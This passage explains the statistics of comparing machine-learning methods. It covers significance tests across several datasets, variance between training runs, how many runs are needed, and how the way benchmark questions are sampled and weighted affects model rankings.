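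Cross-validation evaluates a training procedure rather than a particular trained model. It cannot help a company compare two language models that it can only rent, because the company cannot retrain them.

### Comparing methods over several datasets

Researchers often test a new method on several datasets, hoping that small, consistent gains will together be convincing evidence. If the question is whether a method tends to win on datasets of this kind, the sample size is the number of datasets, no matter how many examples each one contains. Researchers usually compare two methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the gaps by size and compares the rank totals of the wins and losses. For more than two methods, they usually use the Friedman test. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine-learning papers often use only three to five datasets, too few for these tests to have much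 power.

With only five datasets, the exact Wilcoxon test can never reach significance at the 5% level, for the same reason that a comparison of two models with only five disagreements cannot. With six datasets, it can reach significance only if the new method wins on every one. If the new method wins on three quarters of all datasets, a test that only counts wins needs about 30 datasets for 80% power. The Wilcoxon test may need fewer, because it also uses the sizes of the gaps.

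For a handful of datasets, Bouthillier and colleagues describe another approach, by Rotem Dror and colleagues, which accepts a method only if it improves on every dataset after a correction for multiple comparisons. Each dataset needs a test set large enough to detect the gain. With 80% power on each of five independent datasets, a method that is truly better on all of them would pass only 33% of the time. With ten such datasets, it would pass only 11% of the time. Neither approach supports claims about datasets in general, because researchers choose datasets for convenience and not at random.

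### Noise that more test examples do not remove

A larger test set does not reduce the variation between training runs of the same method. Bouthillier and colleagues measured this variation on five tasks, including image classification, sentiment analysis and protein binding prediction. They trained 200 models for each source of randomness, varying only that source. Redrawing the training and test data caused the most variance. The network's random starting values generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the random choices in the hyperparameter search.

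On the classification tasks, the variation from redrawing the data matched the standard-error formula for the test set, so the main problem there was the limited number of test examples. A larger test set would have reduced this error, but not the variation between runs. If two methods' true accuracies each have a standard deviation of half a point across runs, a comparison of one run each has a standard error of 0.7 points even with unlimited test data. Detecting a one-point gap with 80% power would take about four runs of each method.

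Bouthillier and colleagues compare methods A and B by counting how often a run of A beats a run of B on the same split of the data. They call A better if the 95% interval for this share lies entirely above 50% and its upper end is above 75%. They chose the 75% threshold to match the size of typical published improvements. By Gottfried Noether's formula, 29 runs of each method are needed to keep false positives and misses at 5% each when the true share is 75%. But that formula is for a test that compares every run of A with every run of B. Counting wins in 29 matched pairs is less powerful, and by the normal approximation it detects a true share of 75% only about 80% of the time.

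Twenty-nine runs are feasible for small models but not for a large language model whose training takes months. Repeating the search for settings in every run takes the most computing time. Bouthillier and colleagues found that searching once and randomising everything else cut the computing time for 100 runs from 1,070 hours to 21. Sharing settings makes the runs' results correlated, so the formula for correlated scores applies again and adding runs eventually stops helping. Varying only the starting values, as is common, was at best about as informative as two fully independent runs.

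Test data that differ from the intended use cause an error that neither more examples nor more runs can reduce. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew 1,000-question tests from one large pool in four ways, including at random, evenly by subject, and with the mix of subjects that users bring to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. It repeated this 100 times and compared each model's ranks under every pair of methods. In English, the ranks differed significantly in 53% of these comparisons, and some pairs of models swapped places. Ndzomga cites a finding that seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks had flaws such as tasks that a trivial agent can pass.

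If the test contains the right kinds of questions in the wrong proportions, researchers can weight them to match the intended use, though this makes the score less precise. Suppose programming makes up 10% of a 1,000-question test but 60% of what a company needs. Each programming question gets a weight of 6 and each of the rest a weight of 0.44, and the weighted score is about as precise as one from 265 equally weighted questions. If the test contains no programming questions, weighting cannot help, and the company has to write some.
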